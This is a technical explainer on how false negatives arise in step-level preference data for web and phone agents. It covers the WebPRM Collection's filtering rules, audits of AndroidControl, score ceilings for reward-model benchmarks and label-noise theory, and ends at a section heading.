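# False negatives in step-level preference data and how they narrow what an agent may do

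## How one demonstrated action becomes a set of right and wrong labels

A false negative in step-level preference data is an action that would have served the user well but is labeled wrong. These errors arise when developers train AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by operating a web browser, a phone or other software. Developers often start from recordings of a person or a stronger system doing the task. Each recording shows one good action per step and no bad ones. Many training methods also need bad actions, so developers have a model propose alternatives for each step. They label these alternatives wrong because they differ from the recorded action, even though some would have worked just as well.

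Suppose an agent has to find a Sony camera in an online shop. The person who recorded the task typed "Sony Camera" into the search box. A model that sees the same page proposes clicking on the search box and then typing. Either way, the shop lists its Sony cameras. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) use this example to show that an action can differ from the recorded one without being a mistake. They also built the WebPRM Collection, a dataset of right and wrong web actions in which false negatives are easy to trace.

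### States, actions and the acceptable set

At every step the environment has a state, which includes the open page, the contents of any forms and the items in the shopping cart. The agent sees only part of this state. In Kim and colleagues' setup, it receives a screenshot and an accessibility tree, a text outline that numbers each button, link and input field. It responds with an action, such as clicking element 423, scrolling down or filling a field with text. The policy is the model that chooses these actions, treated as a probability distribution, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent works from what it has observed so far, not from the full state, but the usual notation uses $s$ for both.

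A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions that a human or an expert system produced while completing the task. Its action at a given step is the demonstrated action, $a^+$. An action that some policy proposes at the same step is a sampled alternative, $a^-$. The minus sign means that the action is labeled wrong, whether or not it is. An action is acceptable if the agent can still complete the task as the user wants after taking it, and the acceptable set of a state contains all such actions. In the camera shop, that set might include typing into the search box, clicking on it, and opening a "Cameras" menu, but the demonstration shows only one of the acceptable actions. A false negative is a sampled alternative that is also in the acceptable set.

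Which actions should be labelled right depends on the software as well as the plan. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight search in Chrome where the agent had to click on the search bar before typing, so GPT-4o made an error when it typed first. In Kim and colleagues' format, the fill command includes the number of its target field, so the agent can type without clicking first. A rule that treats the two orders as interchangeable would be correct for that format but would mislabel GPT-4o's action in Chrome as right.

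The labels often serve as training data for a process reward model, which scores each step of an agent's work, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished attempt. Kim and colleagues argue that web agents need scores at each step because some actions cannot be undone. A mathematics model can write eight solutions and let a scorer pick one, but an agent that books eight flights may be unable to return the tickets.

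### Three uses of the labels

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations needs no negative labels. Imitation learning raises the probability of each demonstrated action by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+)}\big[\log \pi(a^+ \mid s)\big].$$

Raising the probability of the demonstrated action makes the other actions in that state less likely, because probabilities sum to one, but the loss singles out no particular alternative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Agentic Critical Training* that the model therefore learns nothing about how other actions compare with the demonstrated one. Researchers sample alternative actions to supply this comparison, then use them to train a reward model, adjust the policy directly, or set the agent's rewards during reinforcement learning.

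Hu and colleagues train a reward model on single actions. They give every demonstrated action a reward of 1 because they assume the human chose well. They then have GPT-4o or another policy propose further actions, which they label by comparing them with the recorded ground truth. The model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the label. If an acceptable alternative is labelled 0, the loss pushes its score towards 0, regardless of the demonstrated action's score.

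Or the reward model can learn from step-level preference pairs: two actions for the same state, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores $r$ into the probability that one action beats the other:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a^+)}}{e^{r(s,a^+)} + e^{r(s,a^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-))$. Only the difference between the scores matters. If typing and clicking in the camera shop both score 3, the formula gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. Lowering the score for clicking to 1 cuts the loss to 0.13. Two equally good actions should tie, yet the loss falls as their scores move apart, and the pair contains nothing to stop this. Kim and colleagues trained one version of their model with this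 loss. Their main version instead writes out a judgement of the agent's progress against a checklist of subgoals, and it learned from the same data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can put the policy's own probabilities where the scores stood. Written for actions, the loss is

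$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually a copy of the policy before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the new policy close to it. One term of the gradient raises the probability of the preferred action, and another lowers the probability of the rejected one. The gradient is largest where the policy currently ranks the rejected action above the preferred one.

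In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) build a preference pair at each step of an expert recording. They sample four actions from the current policy, then discard any that they cannot parse and any equivalent to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with its arguments in another order. They label the remaining action with the highest probability under the policy as rejected, without executing it. This is meant to train against the policy's most likely mistake, but the most likely alternative to the expert's action may not be a mistake. For example, if the samples include a click on the search box, which the policy strongly favours, and a click on an irrelevant link, to which it gives little probability, the search box click is labelled as rejected.

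In reinforcement learning, the comparison is a matching reward, which is 1 when the agent's action equals the demonstrated one and 0 otherwise. *GUI-Shift* (2025) uses nearly this rule. For most actions, the type and every parameter must match, but a click earns the reward anywhere inside the target element. *UI-R1* (2025) likewise checks the action type and click position. Other versions give partial credit. The rule-based baseline in *PRO-CUA* (2026) compares typed text by word overlap and adds a small bonus for well-formed output.

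What a zero does to the policy depends on the algorithm. A common choice is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which samples several actions for the same state and compares each reward with the group's average. The advantage of sample $k$, the quantity that decides how far its probability moves and in which direction, is

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma_r + \delta},$$

with $\mu$ the mean reward of the group, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant. Suppose the agent samples four actions in the camera shop. One types into the search box like the demonstrator, one clicks on the box, and two follow irrelevant links. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The match gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so the useful click receives the same push downwards as the irrelevant links. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*,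 call this situation partial verifiability: several actions may be correct, and the data can confirm only one of them.

### How the WebPRM Collection came about

Kim and colleagues took their websites from Mind2Web, an earlier dataset of web tasks, and dropped those that block automated browsers, which left 50. After a three-hour training session, each annotator took three or four sites and wrote five easy, ten medium and five hard tasks for each. The annotators then carried out their own tasks in a tool that recorded every observation and action. For each task they also wrote judge code, a short program that checks whether a run has reached the goal.

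The judge code then had to return "success" on the annotator's own recording, and the annotator revised the code if it did not. After that, project managers reviewed all the recordings by hand and discarded 15% of the data. That left 851 tasks (244 easy, 426 medium and 181 hard), with typical lengths of about five, nine and 20 steps respectively. These checks give good reason to trust the demonstrated actions, but they did not cover the rejected actions, which machines generated later.

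For each demonstrated action, the researchers sampled candidate actions from several policies. They ran Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model that reads text and images, with and without screenshots. They also used a smaller Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on the collection's own demonstrations. They gave GPT-4o-mini the demonstrated action and had it produce different ones. Using several policies makes the rejected actions more varied, but it also brings in models good enough to find a second workable route, probably including the one fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

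An action that differs from the demonstrated one may still be good, so Kim and colleagues wrote rules to filter such actions out of the rejected set. They kept at most five rejected actions per step, which left 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 demonstrated ones, or about 3.3 each.

The rules depend on the type of the demonstrated action. The last column below gives hypothetical examples of what can slip past them.

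| Demonstrated action | When the alternative counts as wrong | A good action the rule can still reject |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll, or go to an address | Its operation type differs | Clicking the link that leads to the same address |
| Send a message to the user | Its operation type differs; GPT-4o also checks correctness | Opening one more page to confirm the answer first |
| Drag and drop | It is not a drag, scroll or hover | Typing a maximum price instead of dragging the price slider |
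| Click or double click | It has a different target and is not semantically equivalent | Opening the "Cameras" menu instead of clicking the search box |
| Click or fill | It has a different target or unrelated input; a mere change of order on the same element is exempt | Typing the query into a second search box on the page |
| Anything else | Its type or arguments do not match and do not lead to an equivalent outcome | A shortcut whose equivalence the check overlooks |

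In the camera example, typing into the box straight away and clicking on it first both act on the same element, so the filter drops that pair under the exemption for a change of order.

Scrolling has no such exemption. Suppose the demonstrator scrolled down the list of Sony cameras to find a cheaper one, while a sampled policy proposed clicking "Sort by price". The rule would reject the click because the demonstrated operation was a scroll. Clicking on the right camera would also be rejected, even if it were already at the top of the list. The label depends only on the type of operation, not on the page that results. The rule also errs in the other direction, since a scroll the wrong way has the matching type and is therefore not labeled negative.

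This rule applies often, because scrolls, clicks and fills are the most frequent actions in the demonstrations. When the demonstrated action is a scroll, none of the rejected actions for that step can be a scroll. This helps to explain why Kim and colleagues found proportionally fewer scrolls and more clicks among the rejected actions than among the demonstrated ones. A reward model could learn some of that pattern without learning anything about the task. Kim and colleagues leave a remedy to future work.

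They also write that the filter as a whole improves the negatives considerably but "cannot guarantee correctness in all cases". They added a round of manual filtering for WebRewardBench, the much smaller test set they released alongside the collection. They mention no such round for the rejected actions in the training data, so the number of those that were acceptable would have to be measured separately.

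### "Worse" is not "wrong"

We have to decide what a label means before we can count the errors. Suppose the demonstrator clicked on a camera in the list of results, and the sampled policy scrolled down first to see what else was there. The scroll adds a step or two, but the agent can still buy the camera, so it is accurate to label the scroll worse than the demonstrated click but not to label it wrong.

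Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, offer a way to make this precise. They argue that the actions of agents, unlike steps in a mathematical proof, have no clear-cut correctness, and they score them with two quantities from reinforcement learning:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \text{the expected success of policy } \pi \text{ after taking } a \text{ in } s, \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

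where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions the policy would take. An action can have a negative advantage $A$ and still leave a high chance of success $Q$. That is the slower or riskier route, and calling it wrong would require a $Q$ near zero. Even then one has to ask whose failure it was, because a weak policy may botch the task after a perfectly good action. Extra steps, for their part, do not lower $Q$ at all unless the agent faces a step limit or the reward shrinks with time.

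In Xi and colleagues' own example, an agent that clicks the wrong button and lands on the wrong page can press "back" and carry on. Taken literally, the tolerant definition of an acceptable action therefore covers almost any click that the agent can undo, including obvious mistakes. Most people would accept only actions that belong to a sensible route to the goal, but two careful annotators may well disagree about which actions those are.

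The label means different things in different training papers. Chen and Yuille call the sampled action a "wrong action". Liu and colleagues, who reward a model for picking the expert's action out of a pair, assume only that sampled actions are "on average, inferior" to the expert's, which can be true even if many individual pairs are mislabelled. The label has an even weaker meaning in *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They first fine-tune their agent on 20,000 recorded runs, but build the preference pairs without any demonstrated action. At each step the agent executes several sampled actions, a language model picks the best after seeing the results, and all the others become "dispreferred". If three of five actions work, two working actions are rejected, but their label is still correct if it means only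 "not the best".

| What the sampled alternative is really like | Is "worse than the demonstration" true? | Is "wrong" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the demonstrated action | No | No |
| Equally good | No | No |
| Slower, but it works | Yes | No |
| It makes the task fail | Yes | Yes |

A negative label on a slower but workable action is correct if the label means "worse", but it is a false negative if the label means "wrong". The same dataset can therefore have a low or high error rate depending on the reading, even if people agree on what every action does.

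The training method matters too. A Bradley-Terry pair encodes only an order, so a pair that ranks the quick route above the slow one is sound. A single-action scorer that learns 0 for the slow route, or a matching reward that gives it zero, treats it exactly like failure. But the pairs in the WebPRM Collection only compare the demonstrated action with a rejected one, never two rejected actions, so for any given state the labels contain no information on whether the slow route is better than the hopeless one. An agent needs that information whenever the demonstrated action is not among the options it is considering.

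*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a later reward model on the same collection and treats the labels both as rankings and as verdicts on correctness. The model is prompted to choose the "better" of two responses, but the paper describes accuracy in terms of the "correct" action. In the paper's example of the data, an agent is looking for the 2026 submission page on a conference website. The preferred action clicks "Call for Papers" and the rejected one clicks "About", which might well contain a link to the same page. The ranking is reasonable, but the example doesn't show that clicking "About" is a mistake. The paper's own benchmark uses a stricter standard. Its positives come from the shortest successful runs, and its negatives are limited to actions that were "clearly invalid or non-progressing", with a manual review to discard any that might still work.

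In the WebPRM Collection, a rejected action is meant to be wrong, not merely second best, because Kim and colleagues say that the filter keeps only "clearly invalid" actions. A slower action that still gets the user the camera is therefore a false negative if it is labeled as rejected.

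## How often a rejected action was acceptable

The direct way to count false negatives is to draw rejected actions at random, carry out each one and see whether the agent can still finish the task. A sample of 500 would estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. Kim and colleagues don't report such a count for the 30,960 rejected actions in the WebPRM Collection. Audits of similar datasets check the demonstrated action, or look only at steps where several agents did badly, so their percentages need converting before they apply to rejected actions.

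### Steps that three agents all failed

The most detailed audit is of AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks that developers use for both training and testing. In the test, an agent sees one screen from a recording and scores a point if its action matches the demonstrated one. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, began to doubt the labels because training on more of this data sometimes made their models less accurate.

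The first change was to how clicks are scored. The original rule allows little or no distance between the agent's click and the demonstrator's, so a click on the left end of a button can fail because the demonstrator clicked the middle. The new rule accepts any click inside the same button or field.

Then they corrected the tasks themselves. Three agents (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) attempted every step, and only the steps that all three failed went on to review. A language model read each of those steps together with the failed attempts, gave a cause, and proposed a new instruction or a new reference action. Human experts checked a large random sample of the proposals, though the paper doesn't give the size of the sample or the rate at which the experts disagreed with the model. The review found three kinds of flaw:

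| Flaw | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid actions | 8.12% | To find a venison goulash recipe, the demonstrator typed a query. Clicking on the search bar first would also have been right. |
| Unclear task | 24.13% | The user wants inspiration from one artist's literature artwork, with no hint of where in the app to look. The reference action opens the search section. |
| Wrong reference action | 37.63% | Search results for literature art are already on the screen, but the reference action is a swipe to the left. |

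Leung and colleagues write that these flaws affect over 70% of AndroidControl's samples, while their introduction puts the flawed part of the benchmark at about 30%. The percentages in the table almost certainly describe only the reviewed steps, because 70% is too high for the whole benchmark. Qwen3-VL-235B alone matched the reference action on 61.2% of steps under the original click rule and 71.7% under the looser one, and the steps it matched were not reviewed. Reviewers could therefore have found flaws in at most 39% of all steps, or 28% under the looser rule. The labels "~30% of All" and "~20% of All" in a diagram of the process would fit this reading, since 70% of 30% is 21%.

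Steps flagged for several valid actions fall from 8.12% to at most 2.3% when measured as a share of the whole benchmark, or to at most 3.2% if the researchers chose the steps for review under the original click rule. All three flaws together account for at most 20% of the benchmark, or 27% under that rule.

Even so, 2.3% is not the share of steps with more than one good action. The audit skipped any step where at least one of the three agents matched the demonstrator, so it missed any false negatives on those steps. Suppose that in the camera shop one agent had typed into the search box like the demonstrator, while the other two opened the "Cameras" menu. Both menu choices would have counted as errors despite being good actions, and the step would have passed as sound.

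The other two flaws can also hide false negatives. When an instruction doesn't say where to look, several routes may be reasonable. In the art app, an agent that clicked one of the results would have been right and the demonstrator wrong, so a preference pair built from that step would have its labels reversed.

The success rates before and after correction better indicate how often a rejected action was acceptable. The last column of this table is calculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper.

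| Agent | Original benchmark | With the looser click rule | With corrected tasks as well | Remaining failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% (+7.9) | 54.4% (+5.0) | 10% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% (+6.9) | 57.5% (+4.3) | 9% |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% (+8.6) | 70.7% (+3.1) | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% (+10.5) | 76.5% (+4.8) | 17% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% (+11.5) | 75.3% (+6.2) | 20% |

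Between 61% and 74% of each agent's improvement came with the looser click rule. That part doesn't matter for the WebPRM Collection, where an action names a numbered element rather than a point on the screen, but it does for any matching reward that compares raw coordinates. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the click rule can't explain all of the 10.5 points. Its action-type accuracy rose from 67.3% to 82.9% at the same stage, and a rule about where a click lands doesn't affect whether the agent chose to click, so something else in the evaluation must have changed too.

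Correcting the tasks raised success rates by another 3.1 to 6.2 points. Under the looser click rule, 28.3% of Qwen3-VL-235B's actions still counted as failures, and the corrections turned about one in six of those (4.8 points) into successes. For InfiGUI-R1 and the two GUI-R1 models, they turned about one in ten. These fractions are the closest the audit comes to measuring the share of rejected actions that were acceptable.

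The estimate may be too low, because steps exempt from review may also have contained good actions, or too high, because a clearer instruction may have improved an agent's results even where its first action was wrong. The reviewing model also saw what the agents had tried, which may have made it more likely to approve those actions. The Magma-R1 result calls for particular caution, because Leung and colleagues trained that model on 2,400 samples selected from the curated data. If the difference between Qwen3-VL-235B and the smaller agents is real, then the better the model that proposes the alternatives, the more often its disagreements with the demonstrator are good actions.

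All these scores come from the harder version of the benchmark, in which the agent knows only the user's overall goal. BA TechWorks, the company behind the audit, lists a file of corrected tasks only for that version. The easier version also describes each step, and its files contain only the two click rules.

### Errors in the demonstrated action

Yang and colleagues estimate an error rate of roughly 20% in AndroidControl's action types and coordinates. AndroidControl has a short written instruction for each step as well as the overall goal. They had a Qwen model check whether the demonstrated action in each of 500 samples agreed with its step instruction, and the model removed 102 samples (20.4%). With a sample of 500, the true removal rate could plausibly be between 17% and 24%, and the model may have removed some samples by mistake.

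This check compares what the demonstrator did with a description of what they were supposed to do, without testing any alternative actions. If the instruction is to type and the demonstrator typed, the recording passes, even if clicking on a menu would have worked just as well. The 20% is therefore an error rate for the preferred actions in preference pairs, not for the rejected ones.

On the cleaned samples, models matched the demonstrated action much more often when they were told which step to take. GPT-5, paired with a separate model that locates elements on the screen, matched it on 61.3% of the 398 samples when it knew only the overall goal and on 86.2% when it had the step instruction. GUI-Libra-8B, the larger of Yang and colleagues' two best models, went from 64.3% to 88.9%. On about a quarter of the steps, the models could carry out the demonstrator's action when instructed but did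 not choose it themselves. Some of their choices were surely mistakes and others were good alternatives, but the scores do not separate the two.

An error rate is even harder to infer from the filter Yang and colleagues ran on their training data. They had a model predict the action ten times for each step and dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the label. Together with a check on click coordinates, this cut the data from 170,000 steps to 81,000. A low match rate can mean that the label is wrong, that the step is hard, or that the model keeps choosing a different action that also works. In the last case, the filter drops a step with several good options, which makes the dataset look more uniform than the task is.

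Repeated demonstrations could help to tell these cases apart, because a second person may take a different route through the same task. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early dataset, is large enough to allow this in places. Its Google apps portion holds 625,542 recordings of only 306 instructions, or about 2,000 for each. If an agent's action differs from one recording but appears on the same screen in another successful recording of the same instruction, there is good reason to count it as acceptable.

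The method has limits. Rawles and colleagues asked their raters to avoid unnecessary scrolling and unrelated clicks, so the recordings leave out slower routes that would still succeed. They also started each recording from a random screen, which adds variety but makes exact repeats of a state rarer. The shopping part, where coverage would be most useful for web agents, has only about two recordings per instruction (28,061 recordings of 13,473 instructions). The WebPRM Collection has a single demonstration for each of its 851 tasks, so this kind of comparison is impossible there.

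### Benchmarks with one right answer in five

Researchers test reward models on the same kind of labels. WebRewardBench, Kim and colleagues' test set, has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step comes with the demonstrated action and four rejected ones, which GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models proposed. A reward model gets a step right if it gives the demonstrated action the highest score of the five. WebPRMBench, from Zhang and colleagues, has 1,150 steps in the same format, with rejected actions from a wider range of models. Both contain exactly 707 steps from Mind2Web, so they probably share those steps.

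Neither team reports how many rejected actions it removed by hand. Kim and colleagues applied the same filtering rules to WebRewardBench as to their training data, the WebPRM Collection, so the share of rejected actions they then removed from WebRewardBench by hand would be a fair estimate of the false negatives that remain in the WebPRM Collection.

People filtering by hand can also disagree about what to discard. In one of Zhang and colleagues' case studies, an agent has to create a milestone on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. It can click on "Issues", which leads straight there, or on "Project information". Zhang and colleagues treat the second choice as wrong, yet they call it "an avoidable detour" and note that several paths on GitLab can lead to the same function. The action should therefore count as a negative only if the label means "worse" rather than "wrong".

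Any false negatives that survive put a ceiling on the score that an honest judge can reach. The following calculation is not in either paper. Suppose that each rejected action is really as good as the demonstrated one with probability $a$, independently of the others. A perfect judge recognises all the good actions but has no way of knowing which of them the demonstrator took, so it has to pick among them at random. If $k$ of the four rejected actions are good, it picks the demonstrated one with probability $1/(k+1)$. The expected score is

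$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{4}{k}a^k(1-a)^{4-k}\,\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{1-(1-a)^5}{5a}.$$

In Zhang and colleagues' main measure, the judge instead compares the demonstrated action with each rejected action separately and has to prefer it all four times. When a rejected action is a good alternative, the judge has only an even chance of preferring the demonstrated one, so the measure has a ceiling of $(1-a/2)^4$.

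| Share of rejected actions that are equally good | Ceiling for ranking the demonstrated action first of five | Ceiling for winning all four comparisons | Ceiling for a single comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 82% | 81% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 66% | 90% |

A small error rate thus lowers a perfect judge's score by about twice that many percentage points. The score falls further when the judge has to be right at every step of a task, which Kim and colleagues also measure. On a four-step task with $a$ at 5%, the ceiling falls to 67%.

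Independence is the weakest assumption here, because good alternatives tend to cluster. A home page may offer four ways to begin, while a payment page may offer only one way to continue. For the same average error rate, clustering raises the ceiling. In the extreme case, where all four alternatives are good on 10% of steps and none are good on the rest, a perfect judge would rank the demonstrated action first 92% of the time, compared with 82% under independence.

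The calculation also counts only alternatives that are just as good as the demonstrated action. A slower route doesn't lower the ceiling if the judge is supposed to prefer the quicker one. But if an alternative is better than the demonstrated action, a perfect judge will choose it and be marked wrong every time.

A judge that scores above the ceiling must be recognising the demonstrated action by something other than its merit. The demonstrator's habits are one such clue. Nobody has measured $a$ for these benchmarks, so it's impossible to say outright that a given model has crossed the line, but the pattern of scores on WebPRMBench gives some grounds for suspicion. These are the shares of steps on which a judge preferred the demonstrated action all four times:

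| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning alone | 86.0% | 35.8% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5% | 68.7% |
| WebArbiter-4B | 94.7% | 61.2% |

The last three models learned from the WebPRM Collection, which comes from the same websites as Mind2Web. They had not trained on WebArena's sites. The general-purpose models do worse on Mind2Web than on WebArena, so Mind2Web does not seem to be the easier test. Training on the collection reverses the order. In the simplest case, Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for agreeing with the labels, and its score rose by 47 points on Mind2Web and fell by seven on WebArena.

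If WebArbiter-4B judged on merit alone, its score of 94.7% means that fewer than about 7% of the rejected Mind2Web actions can be as good as the demonstrated ones, even with the most favourable clustering. If the true share is higher, the model must have used clues other than merit. It may have learned a great deal about how those websites work, which could legitimately raise its score, but not above the ceiling.

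Besides habits, a judge on these benchmarks has another clue, the short written reason that comes with each action. A language model wrote the reasons for the demonstrated actions afterwards, already knowing what the person had done, whereas the reasons for the rejected actions came from the models that proposed them. A reward model could learn to tell the two kinds of text apart.

An action's type also helps predict whether it was the demonstrated one, as it does in the training data, although Zhang and colleagues argue that type is not a reliable guide to whether an action is correct. In their counts, filling in a field makes up 20.3% of the demonstrated actions but only 8.3% of the rejected ones. A fill therefore has about a 37% chance of being the demonstrated action, compared with about 18% for a click, though some of that difference may reflect good judgement about when to type.

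The way researchers build the test can matter more than any of this. Kim and colleagues' 8B model ranked the demonstrated action first on 94.2% of the 69 WebArena steps in WebRewardBench. On the 201 WebArena steps in WebPRMBench, the same model preferred the demonstrated action in all four comparisons only 43.9% of the time. The two measures have almost the same ceiling, so their different scoring rules cannot explain the 50-point gap. Kim and colleagues recorded WebRewardBench's WebArena demonstrations themselves, while Zhang and colleagues took WebPRMBench's from successful runs by AI agents and drew the rejected actions from stronger models. Either WebPRMBench's rejected actions are much harder to tell from the right answer, or the reward model had learned to recognise one team's way of doing the tasks.

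## What label-noise theory says the reward model will learn

The best-known result about learning from wrong labels is that a model trained on enough data still ranks actions in the right order if every acceptable action has the same chance of a wrong label. Demonstrations seldom meet that condition, because people have favourite ways of doing a task. An acceptable action that they rarely choose appears in the data mostly as a rejected alternative, so the model learns to give it a low score.

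In the camera shop example, let A be typing into the search box, B opening the "Cameras" menu and C clicking on an irrelevant link. Only A and B lead to the camera. Suppose the dataset holds many such states, and demonstrators choose A in 90% of them and B in 10%. The policy that supplies the alternatives proposes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. Developers drop any proposal that matches the demonstrated action and label the rest as wrong.

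### When every acceptable action runs the same risk

Let $x$ be a state together with an action, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the action is acceptable, given what the model can see. $\eta(x)$ is often close to 0 or 1, but it can lie in between, because the same link may lead to different places on two pages that look alike. Let $\rho_1$ be the rate at which acceptable actions are labelled "wrong", and $\rho_0$ the rate at which unacceptable ones are labelled "right". *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyses the case where both rates are constants, so the chance that an action is mislabelled depends only on its true class. This is usually called class-conditional noise.

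An action can then get the label "right" in two ways. Either it is acceptable and keeps its label, or it is unacceptable and the label flips. Adding the two gives the noisy probability

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta(x) + \rho_0\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big) = (1-\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\eta(x) + \rho_0 .$$

This is a straight line in $\eta$, and it slopes upwards whenever $\rho_1+\rho_0$ is below 1. With $\rho_1 = 0.3$ and $\rho_0 = 0.1$, true probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.64, 0.40 and 0.22. The probabilities move closer together but stay in order. The cut-off changes, so a model that should accept any action with a true probability above 0.5 now has to accept any action with a noisy probability above 0.40. Natarajan and colleagues show that this shift is the only difference between the best classifier for the noisy data and the best one for the clean data. An agent that just takes the highest-scoring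 action doesn't need a cut-off.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a matching result for a common measure of ranking, the AUC. This is the probability that a model scores a random acceptable action above a random unacceptable one, with ties counting half. If $\alpha$ is the share of unacceptable actions among those labelled right, and $\beta$ the share of acceptable actions among those labelled wrong, then

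$$\text{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

The model with the best noisy AUC therefore also has the best true AUC, and developers can find it without knowing either share. If every demonstrated action is good and 10% of the rejected ones are acceptable, a perfect model has a noisy AUC of 0.95, the same as the ceiling for a single comparison at that error rate. Noise does slow learning. Menon and colleagues' bound on a model's remaining ranking error grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, which is only 1.11 in this case.

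When false negatives are the only label errors, $\rho_0 = 0$ and the formula becomes $\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta(x)$, so all scores fall by the same factor. This is one of the standard settings of positive-unlabeled learning, in which a classifier learns from known positives and a pool of unlabeled examples that mixes positives and negatives. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) trace the result to the random-selection assumption, under which every positive is equally likely to be labeled. For agents, that means every acceptable action is equally likely to be the one demonstrated and labeled. Under this assumption, a model that treats the unlabeled pool as negative preserves the ranking, and developers who know the share of acceptable actions in the pool can also recover the true probabilities.

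If demonstrators in the camera shop chose A and B equally often, the assumption would hold. In 100 states, each would appear 50 times as the demonstrated action and 20 times as a rejected one, so both would score 50/70, or 0.71, and C would score 0. With five proposals per state instead of one, A and B would each score 0.33. These scores would be far too low as probabilities, but the two good actions would still tie and the bad one would still rank last.

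### What habits do to the scores

In the example, though, demonstrators prefer A by nine to one. Across 100 states, A is the demonstrated action 90 times and a rejected alternative 4 times, since the policy proposes it in 40% of the 10 states where the demonstrator chose B. B is the demonstrated action 10 times and a rejected alternative 36 times. A scorer that learns the average label for each action, as a model trained on squared error does, gives A a score of 90/94 and B a score of 10/46.

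| Demonstrators' choices | Proposals per state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 5 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0 |

B would serve the user as well as A in all of these states. Its low score comes from how often demonstrators take it and how often the policy proposes it. Extra proposals lower the score further because they add rejected copies of B and no demonstrated ones. Removing duplicates within a state reduces the effect, but B still scores only 0.11 with five proposals.

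The error rate for acceptable actions is therefore no constant. With one proposal per state it is 4% for A and 78% for B, and with five it is 18% and 95%. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cover this case by letting both rates vary with $x$:

$$\tilde\eta(x) = \big(1-\rho_1(x)\big)\,\eta(x) + \rho_0(x)\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big).$$

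The formula looks almost the same, but it is no longer a straight line in $\eta$, so the ranking of two actions can reverse. With five proposals per state, the menu, B, is always acceptable but has an error rate of 0.95, so it scores $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$. Suppose there is also a "Deals" banner that leads to the right camera in only one shop out of five. Demonstrators usually take it where it works, so its error rate is just 0.2 and it scores $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The reward model therefore ranks the banner above the menu, even though the menu always works.

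False negatives can make the reward model prefer the less acceptable of two actions. This happens when that action gets the label "right" more often overall because annotators are much more likely to recognize it when it is acceptable. The banner is one fifth as likely as the menu to be acceptable, but when it is acceptable it is 16 times as likely to be labelled "right" (0.8 against 0.05), so it gets that label 3.2 times as often.

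Inversions can also happen when it is clear which actions work, if demonstrators sometimes make mistakes. Suppose they choose A in 90% of states, B in 5%, and the irrelevant link C, by accident, in the other 5%. With one proposal per state, B scores 0.12 and C scores 0.21. Demonstrators choose B and C equally often, but the policy proposes B twice as often as C, so B collects about twice as many negative labels. A 5% mistake rate is low compared with the roughly 20% of demonstrated actions that Yang and colleagues' model-based check removed from its AndroidControl sample.

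### Uneven errors that leave the ranking intact

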